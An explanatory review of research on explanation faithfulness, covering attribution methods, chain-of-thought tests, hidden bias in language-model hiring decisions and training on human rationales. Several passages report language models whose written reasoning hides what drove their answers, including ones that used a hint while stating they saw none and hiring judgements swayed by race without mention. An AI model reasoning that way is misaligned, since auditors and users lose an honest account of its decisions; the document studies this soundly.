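Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to test whether explanations help people notice a bad rationale. The model learned to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

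The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the model before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

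The explanations seem to have helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, the students already knew about spurious correlations, and nearly half of them had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

In a second example, a model sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94.0% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On web pages about the same subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data was less accurate on the original posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). People with no expertise in machine learning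 were good at picking the better model when they could compare explanations, but they would have picked the worse one if they had relied on accuracy on the original posts.

### When nobody suspects the feature

A fairer test would use features that people don't already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

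They then checked that the models used the feature by adding it to images that lacked it. They counted a model as relying on the feature if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that had the feature in training. For comparison, they trained normal models for which fewer than 10% of predictions switched.

The researchers tested four attribution methods, which did not include LIME. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. Guided backpropagation is a variant of this method. When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the methods usually highlighted the tag, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. The table compares their maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

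| Task | Gradient: model relies on tag | Gradient: model ignores tag | Guided backpropagation: model relies on tag | Guided backpropagation: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model used it.

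Someone who doesn't suspect the tag might inspect only images without one. The maps for these images differed somewhat between the faulty and normal models, but a user normally has only one model and can't make that comparison. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even for images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the attribution methods. It did not detect the blur even when they tested for it, and its results for other concepts did not indicate a problem.

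Finally, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned that the model might rely on spurious features. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Among people who weren't warned, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. The only group that rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, received both the warning and TCAV explanations.

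These results cover only image models and a few methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this work, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all. People can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so a reassuring explanation from a company seeking approval for its model is weak evidence of which features the model uses.

### Reasons in words

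Language models can explain their answers in words, which might reveal features that a map of pixels can't show. They often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested such reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their questions came from *BBQ* (2021), a collection of questions about known stereotypes. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), their version has 2,592 questions, each about two people or groups that differ in one attribute, such as age or race. Each question describes a situation and asks for something the description doesn't reveal. For example, a question might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which one couldn't use the phone. Models relied on stereotypes to answer such questions, but their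 explanations didn't mention the stereotypes.

Swapping the two men's ages could expose this, though reading the explanation wouldn't. If the answer changes from one man to the other, it depended on age. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) turns this idea into a measure of faithfulness. It uses a second language model to change one concept in the question at a time, then compares the concepts that affect the answer with those the explanation implies were important. The paper found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and others that made misleading claims about which evidence affected medical answers.

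Another test adds a hint to the prompt. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

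These percentages depend heavily on how the test is done. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated it with DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the responses the hint influenced. The paper suggests that the result differed because its hints were more explicit, because it counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement, and because the model may have changed. Training also affects the rate. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other language models, and Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, increased the rate by training models to list the relevant facts first.

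One objection is that a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that it needn't describe every internal computation, but they expect it to include all the important causes. A hint that changes the answer seems important enough to include. Brevity also doesn't excuse false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used a hint to answer a question while writing that they saw none.

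A model may also give different reasons before and after its answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compared these reasons on 200 moral dilemmas. For every model whose reasoning they could score, the main type of argument before the answer differed from the main type after it in at least 20% of cases. A single language model classified the arguments, so some of these differences may be classification errors.

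Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and in 21.7% of them the main claims depended on this assumption.

### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

The hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves something out. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, instead test whether the written reasoning leads to the answer. They first let a model solve a problem normally. They then insert a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of its reasoning and let it continue. The result counts as faithful if

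χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1,

where o is the normal output and o′ the output after the flawed argument.

The first test, stance consistency (χ), requires each part of the output to support the same answer as the part before it or identify what was wrong with the earlier part. The second test, causal influence (κ), requires the flawed argument to change the answer that the model's own reasoning supports, its final answer, or both.

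Suppose a model correctly works out that a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has a longest side of 13 and a perimeter of 30. The researchers then insert an argument that the longest side is 16, which would make the perimeter 33. The model could respond in several ways:

| Response to the flawed argument | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with 16 and answers 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
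| Continues with 16 but answers 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Switches to 13 without comment and answers 30 | No | No | No |
| Points out the mistake and answers 30 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition. A model that notices the mistake, explains it and keeps the right answer has done nothing misleading, but it fails the second test. But this can't account for most of the failures, because inconsistency after the flawed argument was the more common cause.

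Han and colleagues tested twelve open models from 2025 on 7,186 problems in seven areas. They left out cases where the flawed argument supported the answer the model had already given. Of the remaining outputs, 49.7% were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Across areas, it ranged from 24.2% for writing code to 70.2% for legal decisions. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

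The type of training seemed to matter more. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples reduced the share of faithful outputs in two families of models, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest this happened because the reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. A model could earn the reward even if its answer didn't follow from its reasoning.

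Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness. The correlation between the two was 0.09 after adjusting for differences between models and tasks (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), so the data don't rule out a modest correlation. Every flawed argument led to a wrong answer, so a model lost accuracy when it followed one. This may have weakened the correlation.

RFEval can't show which features of the input a model used. An answer could follow from the written reasoning even if an applicant's race had influenced which facts the model emphasised in that reasoning.

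### Hidden bias in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for this problem in hiring. They asked language models to decide which candidates to interview and varied the names on otherwise identical résumés to suggest different races or genders. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

In a simple version of the task, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. It also varied unpredictably with the details. With a description of Meta, three leading models had a racial bias of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes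 or no. The bias disappeared when they had to write their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also included the top 10% instruction.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications of three models with significant bias. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a case where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Any change of name might tip a borderline decision, so a single reversal doesn't prove that race or gender was responsible. The consistent gap across many résumés is better evidence.

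As with Amazon's hiring tool, removing names would not have been enough. The researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, although the résumés were otherwise identical.

College names can also suggest prestige or location, so this alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. To investigate further, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a network calculates while processing a text. They found the direction in which the average activations differed between two groups, then moved every activation v to the midpoint along that direction:

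v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here u is the direction, with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint. If the groups' averages along u were 1 and 3, every activation's value along u would become 2. The directions came from a separate dataset that indicated race and gender explicitly, but the change also greatly reduced the bias based on colleges. The models therefore probably treated the colleges as a proxy for race.

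This intervention reduced bias to below 2.5 points in every test on the open models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The experiments still simplified real hiring, since most didn't include a detailed job description.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. A reward model scores these answers during training, so if it gives good answers high scores for bad reasons, the trained model may learn the wrong qualities. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that 19 models gave for their judgements with those of human experts.

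They used GPT-5 to split each expert's explanation into separate points. The models listed their own reasons, up to a fixed number, and another language model matched these to the expert's points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't count several times. The resulting score, called rationale consistency, is

RC = average of (total matching score ÷ number of human points).

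In one example, the models compared two sets of advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second set. They noted that the first set left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second set. o3 matched three of the experts' four points, a score of 75%, and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised the emojis and the clear labels, and noted that the second set had a heading promising fewer than 100 characters, but didn't check the length.

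Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The ranking of models was similar on a second dataset with different annotators, and using a different model to match the reasons made almost no difference. Training a model on the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts raised its score from 25% to 37%.

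However, rationale consistency measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A model could list the experts' reasons without having used them, or use a reason it didn't list. A low score may also mean that the model found good reasons the experts had missed. The paper calls correct judgements with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but this term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, which the test doesn't show. A more direct check on o3-mini would be to lengthen the second set of advertisements beyond 100 characters while keeping the heading. If the verdict stayed the same, that would suggest it didn't depend on the actual length.

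### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a lender's model refused an applicant, and an attribution gives the postcode a high score. The score is a reason to investigate, but the false alarms in the X-ray experiments show that it doesn't prove the model used the postcode. A low score wouldn't rule out a problem either, because the postcode might matter only in combination with another feature, or the model might use another feature as a proxy for it.

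A model's stated reason is a claim that the auditor can test. If the model wrote that it refused the applicant because of missed payments, the auditor can remove the missed payments from the application and run the model again. If the decision stayed the same, that would cast doubt on the stated reason. If the explanation doesn't mention the postcode, the auditor learns almost nothing about whether the model used it.

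Changing only the postcode gives the strongest evidence of whether the model used it. If the model always gives the same output for the same application, and the decision changes when only the postcode changes, the postcode affected that decision. If the model's answers vary at random, the auditor needs repeated runs to compare the effect of the postcode with the ordinary variation.

Such tests can go wrong when the input is difficult to change. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* reports that the language model rewriting the stereotype questions often mixed up which answer referred to which person, until the researchers replaced the descriptions with neutral labels. The results also apply only to the conditions tested. In Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring test, models showed little bias, but the same models became biased once the prompt described a real company.

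Explanations can suggest features to test, and changing those features in the input can show whether the model uses them. But this approach would probably miss a feature like the blurred background, which the attribution methods couldn't reliably detect and few people would think to change.

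## Does training on human reasons make models more robust or fairer?

When a test or an explanation exposes a bad feature, the developer will want to stop the model from using it. Steging and colleagues did this for the hospital benefit by changing the training cases. Developers can also keep the cases and add human reasons to them, either by marking the parts of the input that matter or by writing explanations.

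### Penalising the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the marks into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = Σ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

Here n counts the examples, k the classes and d the features. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability ŷ to the right class, for which y is 1. The second term penalizes the model for being sensitive to features that someone has marked as irrelevant. A_nd is 1 if feature d is marked irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much a tiny change in that feature would alter the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The third term keeps the model's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

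Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding sensitivity to relevant features because nobody knows in advance how sensitive the model should be to them.

The earlier example shows this effect, with a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a spurious one that is right 95% of the time. Each feature is coded as +1 or −1 according to the label it indicates. The most accurate rule gives the core feature a weight of 2.20 and the spurious one 2.94. Its average prediction loss is 0.12, compared with 0.33 for a rule that uses only the core feature. If someone marks the spurious feature as irrelevant, the second term adds about 7.4λ₁ to the most accurate rule's loss and nothing to the core-only rule's. Once λ₁ exceeds about 0.03, the core-only rule has the lower total loss, even though it is less accurate on the training data. A rule with a small weight on the spurious feature has a slightly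 lower total loss still, so the penalty reduces the dependence on that feature but doesn't fully remove it.

Developers usually choose settings like λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but that doesn't work if the held-out data contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much higher, the model doesn't learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance.

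One experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant during training, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for digits without squares. Another experiment combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements, while a network trained with a penalty for relying on them did almost equally well either way.

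The method can also steer a model toward one of two rules that both fit the data perfectly. In a set of tiny coloured images, one rule concerned the corners and the other the top row. Without guidance, the network learned the corner rule every time, but it learned the top-row rule when the corners were marked as irrelevant. This required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

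These are favourable tests, because the researchers had planted the spurious features and knew where they were. The penalty also covers only tiny changes to the input. In principle, a network could be insensitive to slight variations in each shade of grey it was trained on and still give a different answer for each shade.

If nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. Training penalizes each new model for using the features that most influenced the earlier ones, and an expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model reached normal accuracy, but the last models sometimes used the squares again.

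### Highlighted words

Text is easier to mark than images, since people can simply highlight the words that support the label. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared several ways of training language models on such highlights. All of them minimise

L = L_task + λ × Φ(r̂, ṙ),

where L_task is the ordinary loss, r̂ contains an attribution method's score for each word, and ṙ is 1 for highlighted words and 0 for the rest. Φ measures the mismatch. Suppose a person highlights only "great" in "Nolan is a great director", and the attribution scores are 0.6 for "Nolan", 0.4 for "great" and 0 for the other words. The average absolute difference is then (0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.24. A looser version of Φ, the order loss, only requires every highlighted word to score higher than every other word.

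The researchers trained models on short film reviews and tested them on other kinds of reviews. They also trained models on image captions to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on more varied text. The first four columns below show accuracy in per cent. The last two show F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Training | Short film reviews (training source) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews | Captions (training source) | Varied text |
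|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Highlights, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Highlights, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

Highlights made little difference on short film reviews but often helped on other sources. A developer who compared the models only on the training source would have missed most of the benefit and could not have known that the order loss was the best choice for one task and the worst for the other. The size of the gains is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. On long film reviews, the models trained on labels alone had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, more than the 5.7-point gain.

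It is also unclear whether the gains came from better reasons. Joshi, Chan and colleagues warn that an improvement is probably due to lucky random seeds if the mismatch Φ doesn't fall during training. With the settings they adopted, the absolute difference fell by only 1.29% on the short film reviews, so according to the attribution method, the model came to rely only slightly more on the words people had highlighted. Edits that reverse the meaning of a review provide better evidence. They lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for models trained on labels alone and by 1.3 points for those trained with the absolute difference.

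With 1,000 labelled reviews to start from, half an hour of highlighting improved results on data from other sources about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. At the rates the researchers used, a person would highlight about 49 reviews in that half hour, or label about 1,850 in the 24 hours. The results also depended on which reviews people highlighted. Accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5% with highlights on 5% of the training reviews, chosen because no word in them had a high attribution score. It was 76.7%, far worse than with no highlights, when the highlights were on the half that the original model was least confident about.

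### Teaching an image model where to look

Li and colleagues wanted double-correct predictions, meaning correct predictions made for correct reasons, without relying on marked pixels. They asked GPT-4 to list the visible attributes of 1,000 kinds of object, such as the breast, beak and tail of an American robin. The "human" reasons in this experiment, over 4,000 in all, are therefore a language model's account of what people look for. Four people checked the lists for a sample of 150 categories, and two other OpenAI models rated the full set.

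The researchers then trained CLIP to find these attributes in images. Their explanation tool splits CLIP's internal summary of an image into contributions from small patches and compares each patch with the text of a reason, such as "pointed beak". Training adds two requirements to the usual one of matching images to their descriptions:

- The evidence for different reasons must differ by at least a set amount, so that "beak" and "tail" don't both highlight the whole bird.
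- The evidence for all the reasons together must match the name of the category.

(In the paper's final formula, the first requirement has the wrong sign and would pull the evidence for different reasons together.)

The second requirement stops the model from using arbitrary patches to meet the first. Without it, accuracy on a set of bird species fell from 56.0% to 25.8%.

The headline gain in accuracy averages 10.1 percentage points over nine datasets, measured against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the same images and descriptions. But ordinary fine-tuning had made CLIP worse on these datasets, lowering its average from 70.5% to 63.0%. The new method reached 73.1%, which is 2.6 points above the original CLIP, so most of the 10.1-point gain comes from avoiding the loss caused by ordinary fine-tuning.

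The model also became better at locating parts of birds. On a scale where 100 means that the highlighted area matches the part exactly, its average score rose from 14.4 to 21.9. The score for eyes rose from 3.3 to 15.7, and for beaks from 3.1 to 10.1. Despite these gains, the overlap is still small. The scores also depend on the explanation tool. Li and colleagues call the tool faithful because its maps match the outlines of objects, but this shows only that the maps are plausible, not that the model used those pixels.

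One result does suggest that the content of the reasons affected the new model's predictions. When the researchers had the models classify images by lists of attributes and then replaced the attributes with random strings, the new model's accuracy fell by 2.2 points, while the original CLIP's rose by 0.2. However, none of these experiments separated a core feature from a spurious one, the way Waterbirds does, so they don't show whether the new model would still mistake red balloons for a traffic light.

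### Reasons in words

A written explanation can express reasons that highlights can't, such as why two statements contradict each other. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained language models to give an answer followed by an explanation. (Alexis Ross is not the Andrew Ross of the 2017 paper.) They compared these with models trained on answers alone, using six models with 140 to 774 million parameters and two tasks, sentence inference and common-sense questions.

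To measure reliance on spurious features, researchers selected hard test questions, in which words that usually go with one answer appear with another. In the inference data, "sleeping" often goes with the answer "contradiction", so a hard question might contain "sleeping" but have a different correct answer.

On the inference task, explanations made four of the six models more robust when there were few training examples. With more examples, explanations made most models less robust on at least some measures. The results for common-sense questions were less consistent, and most of the gains were no larger than the statistical error. Within each family of models, the larger one generally benefited more, but all the models are very small by current standards.

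The content of the explanations mattered too. The table shows how different kinds affected one of the larger models, BART-large, when it had 1,000 training examples:

| Task | Explanations used in training | Change in accuracy on hard questions (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Matching the question | +2.0 (0.9) |
| Inference | Shuffled between questions | −2.5 (1.6) |
| Common sense | Why the answer is right | +2.2 (1.0) |
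| Common sense | Why the other answers are wrong | −3.7 (1.8) |
| Common sense | Both | −1.7 (1.2) |

Training on shuffled explanations did harm, so the gains don't come merely from having more text to learn. But training on sound reasons for rejecting wrong answers also lowered accuracy. For example, one question asks where to get a dog if you don't have one, and the explanation rejects a neighbour's house because a dog there already belongs to someone. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that explanations may need to be about the right answer to be useful. Each change is only about one to two standard errors from zero, so the pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

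These models wrote the explanation after the answer, so the answer could not depend on the written text. Any benefit had to come from training the model to write explanations. Models that reason before answering might gain more. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, training LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 18 datasets with and without reasoning written by GPT-3.5.

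Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. It rose on the harder ones, by more than 40 percentage points on each of four sets of maths problems. The researchers fitted a line relating the change to the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without reasoning

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would predict a gain on every dataset.) By this formula, reasoning helps if the model would otherwise score below about 84% and hurts if it would score above that. The model has less to gain on a task it already does well, and reasoning in steps gives it more chances to make a mistake.

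Zhu and colleagues kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer, but wrong reasoning can also lead there, as the grid puzzles showed. Their results also concern accuracy on ordinary test questions, not robustness to spurious features. Other models of similar size showed the same mixture of gains and losses. Today's reasoning models are trained much more elaborately, so the 84% threshold may not apply to them.

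### Retraining only the last layer

Some of these methods try to teach the model the right features, but the model may have already learned them and given them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained only its last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer. For the retraining, they used a small set of images in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. On benchmarks such as Waterbirds, this matched or beat more complicated methods.

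The 90%/95% example shows why balancing the data can work. If every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The core feature keeps its log-odds of 2.20. The most accurate rule on the balanced data therefore ignores the spurious feature, and no one has to mark pixels or write explanations.

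Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned to detect. This may have happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where networks relied on one simple feature and did not use 49 better ones. Retraining also requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it in the balanced set. That person must still judge which reasons are bad, but giving each image one label takes much less work than outlining every beak.

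### From robustness to fairness

Ross and colleagues proposed their penalty as a possible tool for fairness. For example, a lender could mark ethnicity as irrelevant in every application, or a company could mark words like "gay" as irrelevant when training a model to detect hate speech.

Marking a protected attribute as irrelevant has the same weakness as removing it. In the car insurance example, the unfair model, Ŷ = X, used only a driver's preference for red cars, so a penalty for using race would not affect it. The counterfactually fair model, Ŷ = 2X − 2A, uses race, so the penalty would push it towards the unfair model. Penalizing the use of X as well would leave the insurer with no information about how people drive.

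Hate speech detection has a different problem, because identity terms are sometimes part of the evidence. Khani and Liang's model missed much more of the abuse containing "gay" when they hid such terms from it. A soft penalty might do less harm, because the model could still use the word to some extent. It would be better for the model to use the word only in combination with its context, as Joshi, Pan and He proposed for "not", but the penalty can't require this because it acts on each word separately.

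Joshi, Chan and colleagues ran four kinds of tests on specific language skills. Models trained on human highlights generally failed fewer of them, except on tests that swap names, places or numbers without changing the right answer. These tests are the most relevant to fairness, because models can treat a name as a sign of gender or ethnicity. A person who highlights "great" in "Nolan is a great director" implies that "Nolan" doesn't matter, but the models apparently didn't learn this reliably.

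### Whose reasons?

All the experiments with highlights assume that people agree on which words matter. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested this assumption in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators and divided each group into people under 36 and people over 37, making six groups. After exclusions, 744 people labelled about ten texts each and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The texts came from two sets of reviews and one set of common-sense questions, and one annotator from every group labelled each text.

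Even when all six annotators chose the same label, they highlighted different words. For example, one question asked where people stand in a line outside. Someone who answers "bus depot" might highlight "people standing", "a line outside" or both. On average, White annotators' highlights were more similar to those of the other groups than young Black annotators' highlights were.

The researchers then compared people's highlights with those that two attribution methods extracted from 16 language models. Their main measure was F1, or 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the model's highlights that are also in the person's, and R is the share of words in the person's highlights that are also in the model's. If a model's highlights contain four words and a person's contain three, with two in common, then P is 1/2, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57.

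The models' highlights tended to match those of older and White annotators best. In both sets of reviews, they matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except among White annotators on film reviews. On the common-sense questions, they matched all groups about equally well. Larger models predicted labels better, but their highlights usually matched the annotators' less well, and the gaps between groups were no smaller.

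The gaps were modest. With one attribution method, the best- and worst-matched groups differed by about 0.05, and the average score across models was 0.29. The models were not trained on human highlights, so their closer match with some groups' reasons must have come from elsewhere, such as the training texts. White annotators' highlights may also have matched the models better because they were closer to everyone else's.

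Jakobsen and colleagues expect models to be less robust for groups whose rationales differ from the models'. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A model's agreement with a group's labels also didn't predict its agreement with that group's highlights, so checking accuracy by group would not reveal the mismatch in rationales. The groups are rough categories. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

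The results matter because training on human reasons requires choosing annotators. If most of them are older and White, the loss will treat their highlights as correct and penalise the model for using words that only other groups consider important. Averaging over all annotators would only partly help, because the largest group would still have the most influence.

### Must a model's reasons match ours?

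People's disagreements are one reason to doubt that human highlights are a good standard, and Dai and Goebel (2026) give another in *Learn from A Rationalist*. They study systems in which one network selects the evidence another uses, like the one that chose a full stop from a beer review. They argue that such a system's task is to discover which features are important in the training data, and these may not be the ones people would choose. Suppose a system predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. A human annotator would highlight the symptoms instead, so the system would score badly for agreement. But its selection would accurately show what it learned from the data, and a reader could see from it that the prediction shouldn't be trusted.

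Some researchers prefer to measure a model's accuracy when it can use only a limited share of the input. This requires no annotators and allows for patterns that people haven't noticed. In one experiment, a small model that could use about 10% of the words in a film review classified 88.1% of reviews correctly. When it also learned from a larger model's word selections and predictions, it reached 90.6%, slightly better than the 88.9% it reached with ordinary training on whole reviews. No person supplied any of the reasons, though the larger model's predictions may account for part of the gain.

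The hospital example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Dai and Goebel draw. The hospital's name is a good explanation because it is faithful, but it is a bad reason for diagnosing cancer, and their measure doesn't separate the two. If the test reports come from the same hospitals as the training reports, a system that selects the name will be highly accurate using very few words, so it will score very well. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the selecting network can also pass hidden signals to the predicting one, as with the full stop. They accept that agreement with people has some use and recommend studies with human users.

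However, a model may find valid reasons that people don't give. It might detect a disease from a faint pattern that radiologists have never described. A hospital's name would stop predicting the disease at new hospitals, but if the faint pattern still predicts it there, with different equipment and patients, the lack of human highlights isn't a good objection to it.

The training loss affects how freely a model can find such reasons. The losses in *ER-TEST* discourage reliance on everything that people didn't highlight, so they would penalise use of the faint pattern. The 2017 loss penalises reliance only on what someone has marked as irrelevant. A hospital using it could mark its own name in the training reports and leave the model free to use anything else in them, including signs that no radiologist would think to mention.
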